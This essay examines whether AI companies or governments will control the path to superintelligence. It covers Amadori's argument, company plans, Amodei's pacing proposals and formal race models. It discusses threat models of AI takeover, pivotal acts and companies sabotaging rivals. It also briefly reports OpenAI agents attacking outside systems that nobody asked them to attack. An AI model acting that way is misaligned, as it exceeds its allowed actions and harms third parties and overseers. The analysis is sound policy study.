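# Can AI companies steer AI development to the end? Race models that leave governments out

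## The view that companies will decide how AI turns out

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable AI systems. Many of their employees, and many outsiders who study the dangers of AI, expect it to reach superintelligence, meaning that it would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. They often picture the years before that point as a race between companies, in which the winner's values and competence determine how things go for everyone else. In this company-centred race model, governments collect taxes, pass a few rules and buy some software, but do nothing that changes who wins.

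In July 2026 a short post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, directly attacked this model. Alex Amadori's *AI Researchers Don't Understand the State* (2026) describes the model as a game between companies "on a board where governments are part of the scenery". Amadori works for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, so he has a stake in the matter. He criticizes researchers who join a company because they see its people as the "good guys", either to help it win or to have influence inside it when it matters.

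1. A company that builds safe superintelligence first has not yet secured anything. A month later somebody else could release a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with human interests, and kill everyone anyway.
2. So the winning company has to prevent every other actor on Earth from building AI irresponsibly. People in the field call such a step a pivotal act.
3. Doing that means gaining control of all the world's governments.
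4. Governments will not let a company do this.
5. So the plan of winning the race and then making things go well fails.

Amadori puts the fourth step as a question (why would anyone think governments would allow it?) and leaves the fifth to the reader. A defender of the companies can dispute several of the steps. Someone who thinks that a well-behaved superintelligence could protect people against a badly behaved one will reject step 2. Step 3 is the boldest, since a company might persuade governments to do the stopping themselves. But a company that needs Washington's agreement, and probably Beijing's, is no longer deciding the outcome by itself. Step 4 is a prediction about how officials will behave, and it depends on their noticing in time.

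Amadori gave reasons for that prediction in *The Three Filters*, an essay from the month before. It argues that anyone powerful who understands what superintelligence is worth will try to take over the leading project, and that the company's own government is best placed to do it. In a hard takeover, officials question the staff just long enough to learn how to use the code and hardware, then remove them. In a softer one, the company still formally exists, but its chief executive has lost effective control and military personnel watch the researchers work. If the home government doesn't notice what is happening, a foreign one steals the technology and outspends the company. Amadori gives a private company "not a chance in hell" of finishing a superintelligence and keeping it. That is a very confident claim for an argument based on incentives rather than on a record of governments behaving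 this way.

Other writers reached much the same conclusion by a different argument. In March 2026 Anthropic was fighting the US Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) over limits on the military use of its models. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, compared the company to a private maker of nuclear weapons. He wrote that if such a firm tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States "would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company" (quoted in Gruber, 2026). The economist Noah Smith agreed in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* He argued that if one company alone controls a superintelligence, its chief executive in effect rules the world, and no state can be expected to tolerate that.

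Smith also quoted Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who thought the department should have cancelled the contract and done nothing more. Ball saw its threats against Anthropic as an assault on private property. But his objection concerns what a government ought to do, and it is consistent with the claim that a government can break a company if it wants to. Thompson's claim also depends on how powerful the technology is, because the state's motive grows with that power, and he granted that the models of early 2026 came nowhere near rivalling the US military. The company-centred picture could therefore describe the present fairly and still mislead about what comes next.

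### Frontier developers, leads and the end-game

"Frontier developer" usually means a company that builds the most capable AI models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model in law as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

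The threshold may already be missing its target. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year had each taken fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology outlet behind 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported the remark. One larger model would be enough to keep Anthropic inside the definition of a developer, but some of the best models on the market could fall outside the definition of a frontier model. (California's Department of Technology has to review both definitions by January 2027 and every year after that.)

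A lead is the gap, in capability or in months, between first place and second. The research group Epoch AI tracks it with an index that combines many capability tests. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed on top for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next longest stay, at a little over three months. According to The Decoder's report on the same research, first place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model held it for about seven weeks.

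The gap between countries is wider. By Epoch AI's count, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. So "a month later" in Amadori's first step is close to the pace at which rivals have been catching up.

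These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic revealed in December 2026 that it had three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and that the November one scored well above its best public model, as 机器之心 reported. OpenAI also had an unreleased model from November. A company's real lead could therefore be longer than its public lead, or there could be no lead at all. The companies are also still arguing about how to measure capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, discussed one candidate, pretraining loss, which tracks how well a raw model compresses text. Kaplan pointed out that it leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

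How much a lead is worth depends on the end-game, the period in which AI becomes powerful enough that whoever controls it could settle how the world is run. Amadori calls the result a singleton, meaning one decision-maker at the top of the world, permanently safe from challenge. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a LessWrong post of March 2025, describes how a seven-week lead could become decisive. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. If the first such system can rapidly improve itself, a small head start grows and the winner takes everything. If improvement stays gradual, the leader's rivals reach AGI before it can do much with its advantage.

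Superintelligence has a political definition as well as a technical one. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban it. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is a lower bar than the usual one. It also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", so the definition depends partly on what an AI could do to a state. The bill is not law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

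### What a state has that a company lacks

The main power that governments have and AI companies lack is lawful force. Anthropic cannot jail OpenAI's engineers, however reckless it thinks they are. A state can use violence within its borders and forbid everyone else to, and Smith argues in Noahpinion that it stops functioning as a state once a private body can defeat it. That is why an American may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun or a nuclear bomb. The Sanders and Casar bill would apply this force to AI through prison sentences of up to 20 years for people, a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and a federal agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

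A state can also tax people to fund its own AI project, while a company has to persuade customers and investors to pay for each new generation of models. States also police the territory where data centres stand and where researchers and executives live. *Whether governments will control AGI* argues that if a whole government wanted control, AI would have to advance very quickly for a company to escape the government of the place where its staff and leaders are.

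Companies use the courts too, and sometimes beat the government there. But they have no courts of their own, so they rely on public courts to recognise their ownership of models, their contracts and their shares, and on public officers to enforce those claims.

The companies do have the models, the people who know how to build them, and speed. In mid-2026 the White House pressed Anthropic to hold back a model. It had no specific legal authority to block a release, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, and Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, though that would have damaged its relationship with the administration. By early July the government had lifted export controls on Anthropic's latest models, but OpenAI's new one was still under some kind of restriction, according to Evans (2026), who complained that the process had been a mess. A critic of the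 company-centred view can point out that officials got their way without a statute. A defender can answer that this was partly because a company chose to go along, and that nobody was yet fighting over anything like a superintelligence.

### What the view has to assume

Few people who hold the company-centred view set it out as a list of premises. It seems to need five.

- **A company will lead.** The front-runner in the end-game is a private firm, and not a government project or a group of roughly equal rivals.
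- **The company will keep control of its lead.** Nobody steals the technology, and nobody takes over the company from outside or from within.
- **The lead can stop others from building dangerous AI.** Being ahead has to turn into power over people who are behind, including people in other countries.
- **Staff can sway how the company uses its AI.** This one matters most to the researcher who is deciding where to work. Amadori calls power inside AI companies "meaningless", because on his account somebody stronger takes the project away first.
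- **No government intervenes decisively before then.** This is the premise people are least likely to say aloud. *Whether governments will control AGI* reports that many researchers were certain governments would not act in time to matter, and that others were equally certain they would.

In a strong version of the view, one company settles the outcome alone. For this to happen, all four premises on the list other than the one about staff must be true. If each had, for illustration, a 70 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all four being true would be about 24 per cent. They are surely not independent, which raises the joint chance, because a company with an enormous lead would find it easier to keep control, stop its rivals and finish before any government reacted. The strong version therefore depends on one company gaining a very large and very sudden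 advantage.

Amadori thinks this is possible but extremely unlikely. In replies to readers, he said it would take an insight so powerful that a company could reach superintelligence quickly and unnoticed, with few employees and little computing power. He added that such a company would have very few people to work on safety, and that everyone else would have to trust whoever ended up in charge of the world. McCandlish's disclosure makes this scenario slightly more plausible, because outsiders had been overestimating the computing power behind Anthropic's models. However, Anthropic already negotiates its releases with the White House, so it is not working unnoticed.

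The weak version of this view is only that a company shapes what governments later inherit. This can be true even if the state eventually takes over, and it doesn't require the company's lead to last or to stop anyone. It also fits the more peaceful of the two futures Thompson offered Anthropic, in which the company accepts a subordinate place and leaves the final decisions about its models to Congress and the President. Even in Amadori's hard takeover, officials take code, documentation and hardware that people at the company made.

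How much that matters depends on what lasts after a government takes over. The government could still use a method for checking that a model is honest, if it chose to. A model's trained reluctance to do certain things is easier to remove, because the new owner can retrain the model. Amadori expects little of either to last, because the government would be racing foreign rivals and because he thinks safety techniques mostly end up making AI more capable anyway.

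## Which forecasts and plans leave governments out, and which do not

In *AI Researchers Don't Understand the State*, Amadori calls the company-centred race model an "extremely common" mistake among people who think about superintelligence for a living. Their private beliefs are hard to check, but several of them have published forecasts and plans, which are a reasonable place to look for the mistake.

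The best-known forecasts and plans all give governments something to do, so the charge that they leave governments out is mostly wrong if taken literally. But plans written from a company's position have a narrower gap, which is that governments hardly ever want the company's AI for themselves. Instead, they help when the company asks, by lending it security experts, passing a regulation it favours or threatening a reckless rival. Amadori's argument depends on governments wanting the AI.

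### Plans written for a company

Holden Karnofsky's *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022) is an early example. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagined that world-changing AI arrives soon, in a world otherwise much like today's. His main actor is a fictional company, Magma, which expects to be able to build such AI within a year and has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. Recent leads have usually been much shorter. His other actor is IAIA, a fictional agency that monitors AI projects and acts against dangerous ones. Karnofsky left open whether IAIA would be a private nonprofit or have a treaty behind it. Its power comes mainly from its reputation, since people expect governments to follow its advice.

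Magma begins by making its own AI safe, guarding it against theft, and striking deals with competitors, even mergers. Once its AI is both powerful and safe, Magma deploys it widely and uses it to stay ahead of less careful developers. National governments become important if this isn't working. IAIA might then recommend that they suppress AI development around the world, using cyberattacks and credible threats of military force if necessary. Magma might lobby for this too, though probably with less success.

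Karnofsky recognized that officials might hear such a warning and wrongly conclude that they should deploy the most advanced AI they can before their rivals do. This is about as close as he came to describing a government pursuing its own aims while Magma is still building. He did expect some governments to try to seize power with advanced technology, but he discussed this under a later phase, when the risk of misaligned AI has fallen. Amadori would move these attempts to the beginning. Karnofsky also assumed that Magma and IAIA both mean well and trust each other, which he admitted was rosy. He did not want Magma to rule anything, and he assumed that by default the same governments would go on governing the same people.

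In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer reused Magma for a plan with shorter deadlines. He assumed that AI would be able to automate AI research within three years, and that vastly superhuman AI might follow within another year. He advised Magma to improve its models about as fast as it can until they speed up AI software research roughly threefold, while spending most of its safety effort on preparing for later dangers. Magma should then aim to hand its research over to trustworthy AI, join other developers in a long pause, or stop and let the others overtake it.

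Clymer's plan involves governments throughout. His first choice is a coordinated pause, if Magma can get one, and he lists lobbying for regulation among the ways to reduce the danger from other developers. Experts told him that extreme security would require close work with government agencies, which have spent years trying to break into companies and have advanced exploits of their own, so he concluded that this work has to start early. Even dropping out of the race could help Magma influence governments, because officials may find a company's warnings easier to believe if it has made that sacrifice.

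In each of these roles, though, the government serves Magma's purposes. An agency that helps secure the models also learns where the company keeps them and how it protects them, which would be useful if the state later wanted to take them. Clymer's three outcomes do not include a state takeover. He mentioned that Magma might by then be part of a joint project, and said the same considerations would apply.

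One of his readers came closer to the problem by imagining OpenAI, then in the lead, announcing that its AI had done something extremely dangerous, shutting down and asking the government for help. The reader thought this had perhaps a 15 per cent chance of getting the most important actors to listen, and that nation states would probably steal the models, the algorithms and the company's internal messages as quickly as they could.

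In October 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turned the government's role into a variable. He sorted strategies into Plans A to D, according to how much political will there is to deal with the risk. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* has that forecasting group's own version of the scheme:

- **Plan A:** Countries reach a strong international agreement.
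- **Plan B:** The United States tries to build a lead of at least a year and to develop the most capable AI that people can still control. It then spends the lead on having AI do alignment research. It works with AI projects that are willing to coordinate and sabotages those that aren't, such as Chinese ones.
- **Plan C:** Companies lead, and the US government has limited involvement. One or more of the leaders are somewhat concerned about alignment, so they gather as much computing power as they can in order to buy time for it later.
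- **Plan D:** Private companies race each other to superintelligence.

This gives safety researchers a decent answer to Amadori. They can prepare for Plan C if they think Washington is likely enough to stay out of the way to make the preparation worthwhile, even if they don't believe it will. But the scale measures the will to reduce risk, and a government can badly want AI without caring much about safety. Such a government might seize the leading company's models and keep racing. Plan D is the closest match for this case, except that the state would take the companies' place.

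*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a longer plan for a company in Plan C. The roadmap assumes that a responsible company leads by one to 12 months, and that its leadership would slow down for several months to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. It sketches four ways the world might then avoid a misaligned superintelligence. The leader could give its rivals an alignment method practical enough for them to use, stay ahead of them, get governments to regulate them, or sabotage them.

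The sabotage in the plan might range from hacking rival projects to a company taking over the world, by superhuman persuasion or with its own military. This is the purest form of the company-centred model, because it treats governments as something a company could defeat. Yet the plan also calls for the company to use its AI to make governments more willing to buy time. The writers think the most likely result is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI. They recommend the plan as the best use of limited resources, but don't predict that any company will behave so sensibly.

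### Forecasts in which the state steps in

People who try to forecast what everyone will do, rather than only advise one company, have given governments a much larger role. The best-known example is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his view, no start-up could handle superintelligence or keep it from Chinese spies, and the national security establishment would step in once it understood what was coming. He allowed that the companies might remain formally private and work with the government somewhat as defence contractors do. The date he predicted is still a year or two away, but his essays show that the AI world had not overlooked the state. Amadori's 2026 argument is very similar, though Aschenbrenner mostly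 welcomed the government project.

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and their co-authors published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. China's government pools its companies' computing power and, early in 2027, steals one of OpenBrain's best models. American officials respond by tightening OpenBrain's security. Later that year, a leak reveals that a newer model may be misaligned. Officials then join a committee that oversees OpenBrain, and the story has two endings, depending on whether the committee slows development.

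In the ending where it does, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to move rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain. So the company doesn't decide alone at the critical moment, but its executives still take part in the decision. Some of the same people have since written Plan A as a full proposal. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regulatory regime with China the plan's "linchpin".

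In the role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising, participants play governments as well as companies and make decisions over several rounds as AI becomes more capable. In 2024 its facilitators reported on the 43 games they had run over four years. Races tended to make the simulated world less stable, and the interests of companies and countries were hard to align. Players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

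The games are weak evidence about real governments. The organisers assigned people to play governments, so governments were bound to act. The games are perhaps more useful as a check on the company plans, because Karnofsky and Clymer each had to imagine the government's moves from Magma's point of view, with nobody assigned to consider what the government wanted.

### What Anthropic has asked of governments

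Another of Clymer's readers thought Magma sounded most like Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written at length about what he wants from governments. He has always given them a role, but that role has changed.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI. They would secure their chip supply, build quickly and keep chips from their adversaries. They would then use their military advantage and the offer of a share in AI's benefits to draw other countries into the coalition. The competition in this plan is between states. Companies appear mainly as the source of the democracies' advantage, and nobody stops them from building.

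Anthropic made a similar point after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, when it asked that the next summit make the democracies' need to keep the lead a central topic. As late as January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.

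Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) was the first of three essays that year asking for progressively stronger government powers over companies like his own. He wanted the United States to regulate the most capable models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test any model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

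Amodei also repeated the call for a coalition of democracies. In this version, members would adopt compatible safety rules and defend one another as well as share chips. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs, and he hoped the whole world would eventually join.

He wanted the new power to block models strictly limited to the four dangers, with protection against political favouritism. He worried that governments could use AI to entrench themselves, through drone armies that never refuse an order or surveillance of everyone at once. He also worried about companies, citing the East India Company as one that took on some of the qualities of a state. He feared that AI would soon be so capable that it "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies".

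In this essay, Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons, "but potentially even more so", when he writes about foreign policy, and to cars, aircraft and drugs when he writes about domestic regulation. These comparisons are in tension, which bears directly on Amadori's argument. States let private firms build aircraft under inspection, but they are much less willing to accept private nuclear weapons, as Thompson and Smith pointed out that spring. Amodei expects that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear material, perhaps fairly soon, and that they may then need stricter rules. He doesn't say whether a private company would still be building them.

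By September he had decided that blocking dangerous releases wasn't enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, though without halting training. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could, he thought, greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps, each with a different actor:

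- **Companies acting alone.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that an employee has. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
- **Companies in democratic countries acting together.** They agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult, so they would need government support.
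- **Governments.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian states, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

The middle step is the part of the plan that most resembles the company-centred model, because companies set the pace and governments clear the legal obstacles. But when Amodei summarised the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he described that step as "democratic governments and industry" working together to govern the pace, which moved governments from a supporting role to a leading one.

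The proposals in the November essay also gave government more power. Amodei now wanted a government agency to be able to stop a company from training a model, not only from releasing it, as the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) explained in *AI: Pacing 2.0*. The agency would apply capability thresholds that a company could not pass without matching safeguards. Parekh thought this came close to requiring a licence to train.

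Amodei also wanted the law to require a waiting period before a company could use a much more capable model to improve the next one. According to Parekh's companion piece, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), he proposed 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic had adopted 14 days for itself and delayed training its next model. States could set stricter rules than the federal law, and obeying it would not protect companies from lawsuits.

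A company that needs a licence to train AI cannot steer it alone to the end, so in November 2026 Amodei does not hold the strong version of the company-centred view. He says his strategy, the "Race to the Top", means setting an example that rivals copy because they want the same recruits and customers, not building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says this works surprisingly well.

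He admits that the strategy also works better for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought this was a bad tradeoff. He argued that rivals copy the racing along with the good practices, and that the practices at Anthropic's "top" are still far from adequate.

OpenAI fits Amadori's description better. On the day Amodei's November essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Parekh, they named no role for government and no means of enforcement. Altman had already said in July that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adjust, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).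 The dilemma is that each company would gain by speeding up while the others slow down, and a limit that nobody enforces does not remove that incentive.

### The objection that companies should not set the pace

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) answered the September essay within days. Dave Karpf, who has long analyzed the manifestos of technology executives, accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine and agreed that commercial incentives make the risks worse. But he objected to the idea that the industry could restrain itself, and he thought that Amodei's proposals all suited Anthropic, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf repeated in his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay the sale.

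Karpf's best argument is about the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf replied that banks put up with supervisors because the government requires them to and backs the requirement with heavy fines. He argued that an evaluator who works inside Anthropic for a fifth of what the person at the next desk earns will eventually apply for a job there. If Anthropic's funders pay the evaluator a matching salary, the evaluator is no longer independent. Karpf thought the result would probably look less like bank supervision than like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

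Other critics worried about the help companies wanted from the government. Some in the industry asked for an exemption from competition law, because rivals who agree to slow down together may break it. Hanley and Rao (2026) called this request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Karpf overstates his case when he writes that Amodei wants people to trust the industry to regulate itself. Three months earlier, Amodei had called for mandatory testing and for a government power to block releases. The November essay answers more of the objection, because its proposal would write the evaluators into law. Karpf can still object that Anthropic is designing the rules it would live under, and that they resemble what it already does. He pointed to Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who had argued that the commission could be much more aggressive in holding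 the industry liable for harm. If she is right, the government can act without waiting for a proposal from Amodei or anyone else.

Karpf and Amadori disagree with the companies for different reasons. Karpf thinks companies could end up setting the pace, and that this would be bad. Amadori thinks the state will take over first, and if so, the arrangement Karpf worries about would be temporary.

### Why the company plans give governments so small a part

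The early AI safety community had many libertarians, but their politics only weakly explain why some forecasts and plans leave governments out. The community grew up partly around LessWrong, whose reader surveys in the early 2010s found a large libertarian minority, although liberals and socialists together outnumbered them. Libertarians usually expect the state to take too much power, so their politics should have made a government takeover easier to imagine. And Karnofsky's last resort, in which governments threaten military action to stop AI projects, is very far from libertarianism.

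It is easier to show that governments were not paying attention. Amodei recalls that for years most policymakers were hard to persuade that anything but a hands-off approach made sense, because they saw AI as the latest consumer app. Safety advocates therefore asked for modest measures, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. He isn't a neutral witness, since his account also excuses Anthropic for not asking for more. But the dates fit his account. Karnofsky wrote shortly before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the first big American and British initiatives on advanced AI safety came a year later.

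Inattention explains less about the plans of 2025. Clymer judged from the trends of the time that the political will to coordinate was probably low, and the reception of Amodei's September essay suggests that he had a point. Parekh recalls that several leading technology executives agreed with the essay within hours, and then Washington called it a hoax. But a government's indifference to a technology while it is weak is poor evidence of how it will treat that technology once it is powerful. Aschenbrenner saw much the same inattention in 2024 and predicted that the government would start paying attention.

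The writers give a more mundane reason, which probably explains more. Clymer says that his plan is for a developer and doesn't directly apply to governments. Karnofsky says that he kept to two actors for simplicity and left the world's governments as they are to avoid distractions. A plan for a company lists what the company can do, so it omits what a government might do, such as nationalising the company. That is a good way to write a plan, but a researcher choosing an employer may misread it as a forecast and conclude that the company will still be in charge at the end.

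Some people expect AI to move faster than governments can. Clymer estimated that the world had at most three years before AI could automate AI research. Amodei warns that political institutions are so slow that AI could go from a toy to something like a country of geniuses in the time Congress takes to act. Someone who leaves governments out for this reason is predicting that they will act too late. But legislation is among the slowest things a government does, and the White House needed no new law when it pressed Anthropic to hold back a model in mid-2026.

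## Race models with companies as players, and what governments change

A mathematical model of an AI race has to specify the players, their goals and their possible moves. The modeler therefore has to decide whether a government is a player, sets the rules or is left out, which a written plan can leave vague. Each option gives different results.

### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) describes an early and very simple model built at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winning team's AI then works with probability s and causes a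 disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of how careful the losing teams were.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity and runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity measures only how much a team minds losing, so people who believe that only their own company is fit to hold this technology have high enmity even if they are friendly with their rivals.

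If every team knows what the others can do, the front team's safety depends on its lead, Δ, over the runner-up. The runner-up starts Δ behind, so to overtake a front team with safety s it has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. That is also the chance that its AI would work, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. If it stays behind, the front team's AI works with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up. It has no reason to overtake as long as

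s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The front team takes as many precautions as it can without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues give its safety level as s = Δ/e, where Δ is the team's lead and e is how much the runner-up minds losing. If Δ/e is more than 1, the team chooses total safety. The winner is therefore safer when its lead is longer and less safe when the runner-up minds losing more.

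This example of what a government could change uses made-up numbers, not the paper's. Two domestic firms have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, a foreign firm has 0.5, and enmity is 0.5.

| What happens | Lead over the runner-up | Enmity | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three firms race | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| The government merges the domestic firms | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
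| It merges them, and enmity rises to 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| The front firm quits and there is no merger | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |

The merger helps because the leading firm's closest rival was in the same country. Once they merge into one project, assumed to be as capable as the better of the two, the runner-up is the foreign firm, which is much further behind. But a merger ordered by a government may look abroad like the start of a national project, and the foreign firm's government may then mind losing far more than the firm did. If that enmity doubles, two-thirds of the gain in the winner's safety disappears.

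A merger makes the race safer only if it multiplies the lead by more than it multiplies enmity. In the example, the lead grows fourfold and enmity at most doubles, so the merger helps either way. If the foreign firm's capability were 0.75, the lead would grow only from 0.1 to 0.15. If enmity then doubled, the winner's safety would be 0.15, which is lower than without the merger.

The last row, where the front firm leaves for good, is more surprising. The firm with capability 0.8 then leads the foreign one by 0.3, so it can choose a safety of 0.6 and still win. The firm that quit values this outcome at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 it would have got by winning. So it would rather quit than win, provided it can convince the others it won't come back. This supports Clymer's suggestion that a leading company might do best to stop. The result depends heavily on the numbers, though.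 The two front firms here are nearly level and the third is far behind, and at an enmity of 1 the leader would get nothing from anyone else's success and would stay in.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that more knowledge can make disaster more likely. With three teams, capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and enmity of 0.5, their formulas give a 33 per cent chance of disaster if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If every team knows all three capabilities, the chance is 53 per cent, because a team that can see a rival just behind it takes more risks. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance is about 63 per cent. Companies already know a good deal about their own models, so having outsiders measure and publish what each company can do would make the race somewhat safer under these assumptions. With higher enmity, and with skill counting for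 more than risk-taking, publication can make the race more dangerous instead.

The paper never says whether its teams are companies or countries. It recommends building trust "between nations and groups", merging projects and agreeing on common aims, and governments could help with all three. But the model has no authority above the teams that could order them to take precautions or take the AI away from the winner after the race.

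### Three companies racing for a prize

In November 2026 Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published a model in which the players are plainly companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) covers the "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research, and capability research, which makes their models more powerful. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent, and each lab decides how much of the rest goes to capability research.

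A lab that finishes the takeoff period earlier is more likely to win commercial leadership. With Gan's numbers, a lab that finishes a year before two equal rivals wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third if all three finish together. But speed leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up, and a catastrophe at any one lab destroys what all three stand to gain.

When the labs race, each puts half of its computing power into capability research. The takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Gan compares this with a rule that sets the same research share for every lab, at the level that best serves their combined interests. The share drops to 0.06 per cent, the takeoff period lengthens to 69 months, and the risk falls to about 6 per cent. Such a small share is close to a pause, although the labs would keep selling their existing models.

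These outcomes are far apart because a lab that slows down alone faces a different bargain from one that slows down with everybody else. Gan adds up the monthly danger over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard, and asks how much of it an extra month must remove before the delay is worthwhile. For a racing lab the answer is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 per cent. κ measures how strongly an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning and is 0.075 per month. Gan sets π, the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, at one half. With three labs, the total is about 0.083.

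The first term is three times r because a lab that slows down alone reduces only its own third of the danger but bears the full loss from arriving late. The second term is the incentive to win the prize, and it makes up about nine-tenths of the total. Under a common rule, the labs arrive together, so none falls behind, and a month's delay reduces the danger at all three. An extra month then needs to remove only 0.0025 from the cumulative hazard, about a thirty-third of what is needed when a lab slows down alone. The labs therefore accept many more months of delay.

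Restraint by one lab lowers the risk much less. If a single lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction that the full rule achieves. Most of this fall comes from having one fewer dangerous project. By Gan's formula, the risk would fall to about 61 per cent even if the other two labs carried on as before. They do cut their research, from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, but this lowers the risk by only about four more points. A promise by all three to keep to the low share wouldn't hold, because each would gain by breaking it.

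Amodei could fairly object that this leaves out his Race to the Top, because rivals in Gan's model react only to their odds of winning the prize and not to a good example. Gan did test a case in which every lab devoted 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5. The racing labs offset part of the benefit by raising their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the risk fell to about 54 per cent. That is slightly better than having one lab nearly stop, so a very successful Race to the Top would do some good. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4 per cent. Gan makes the same distinction between safety work and speed limits when discussing the accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

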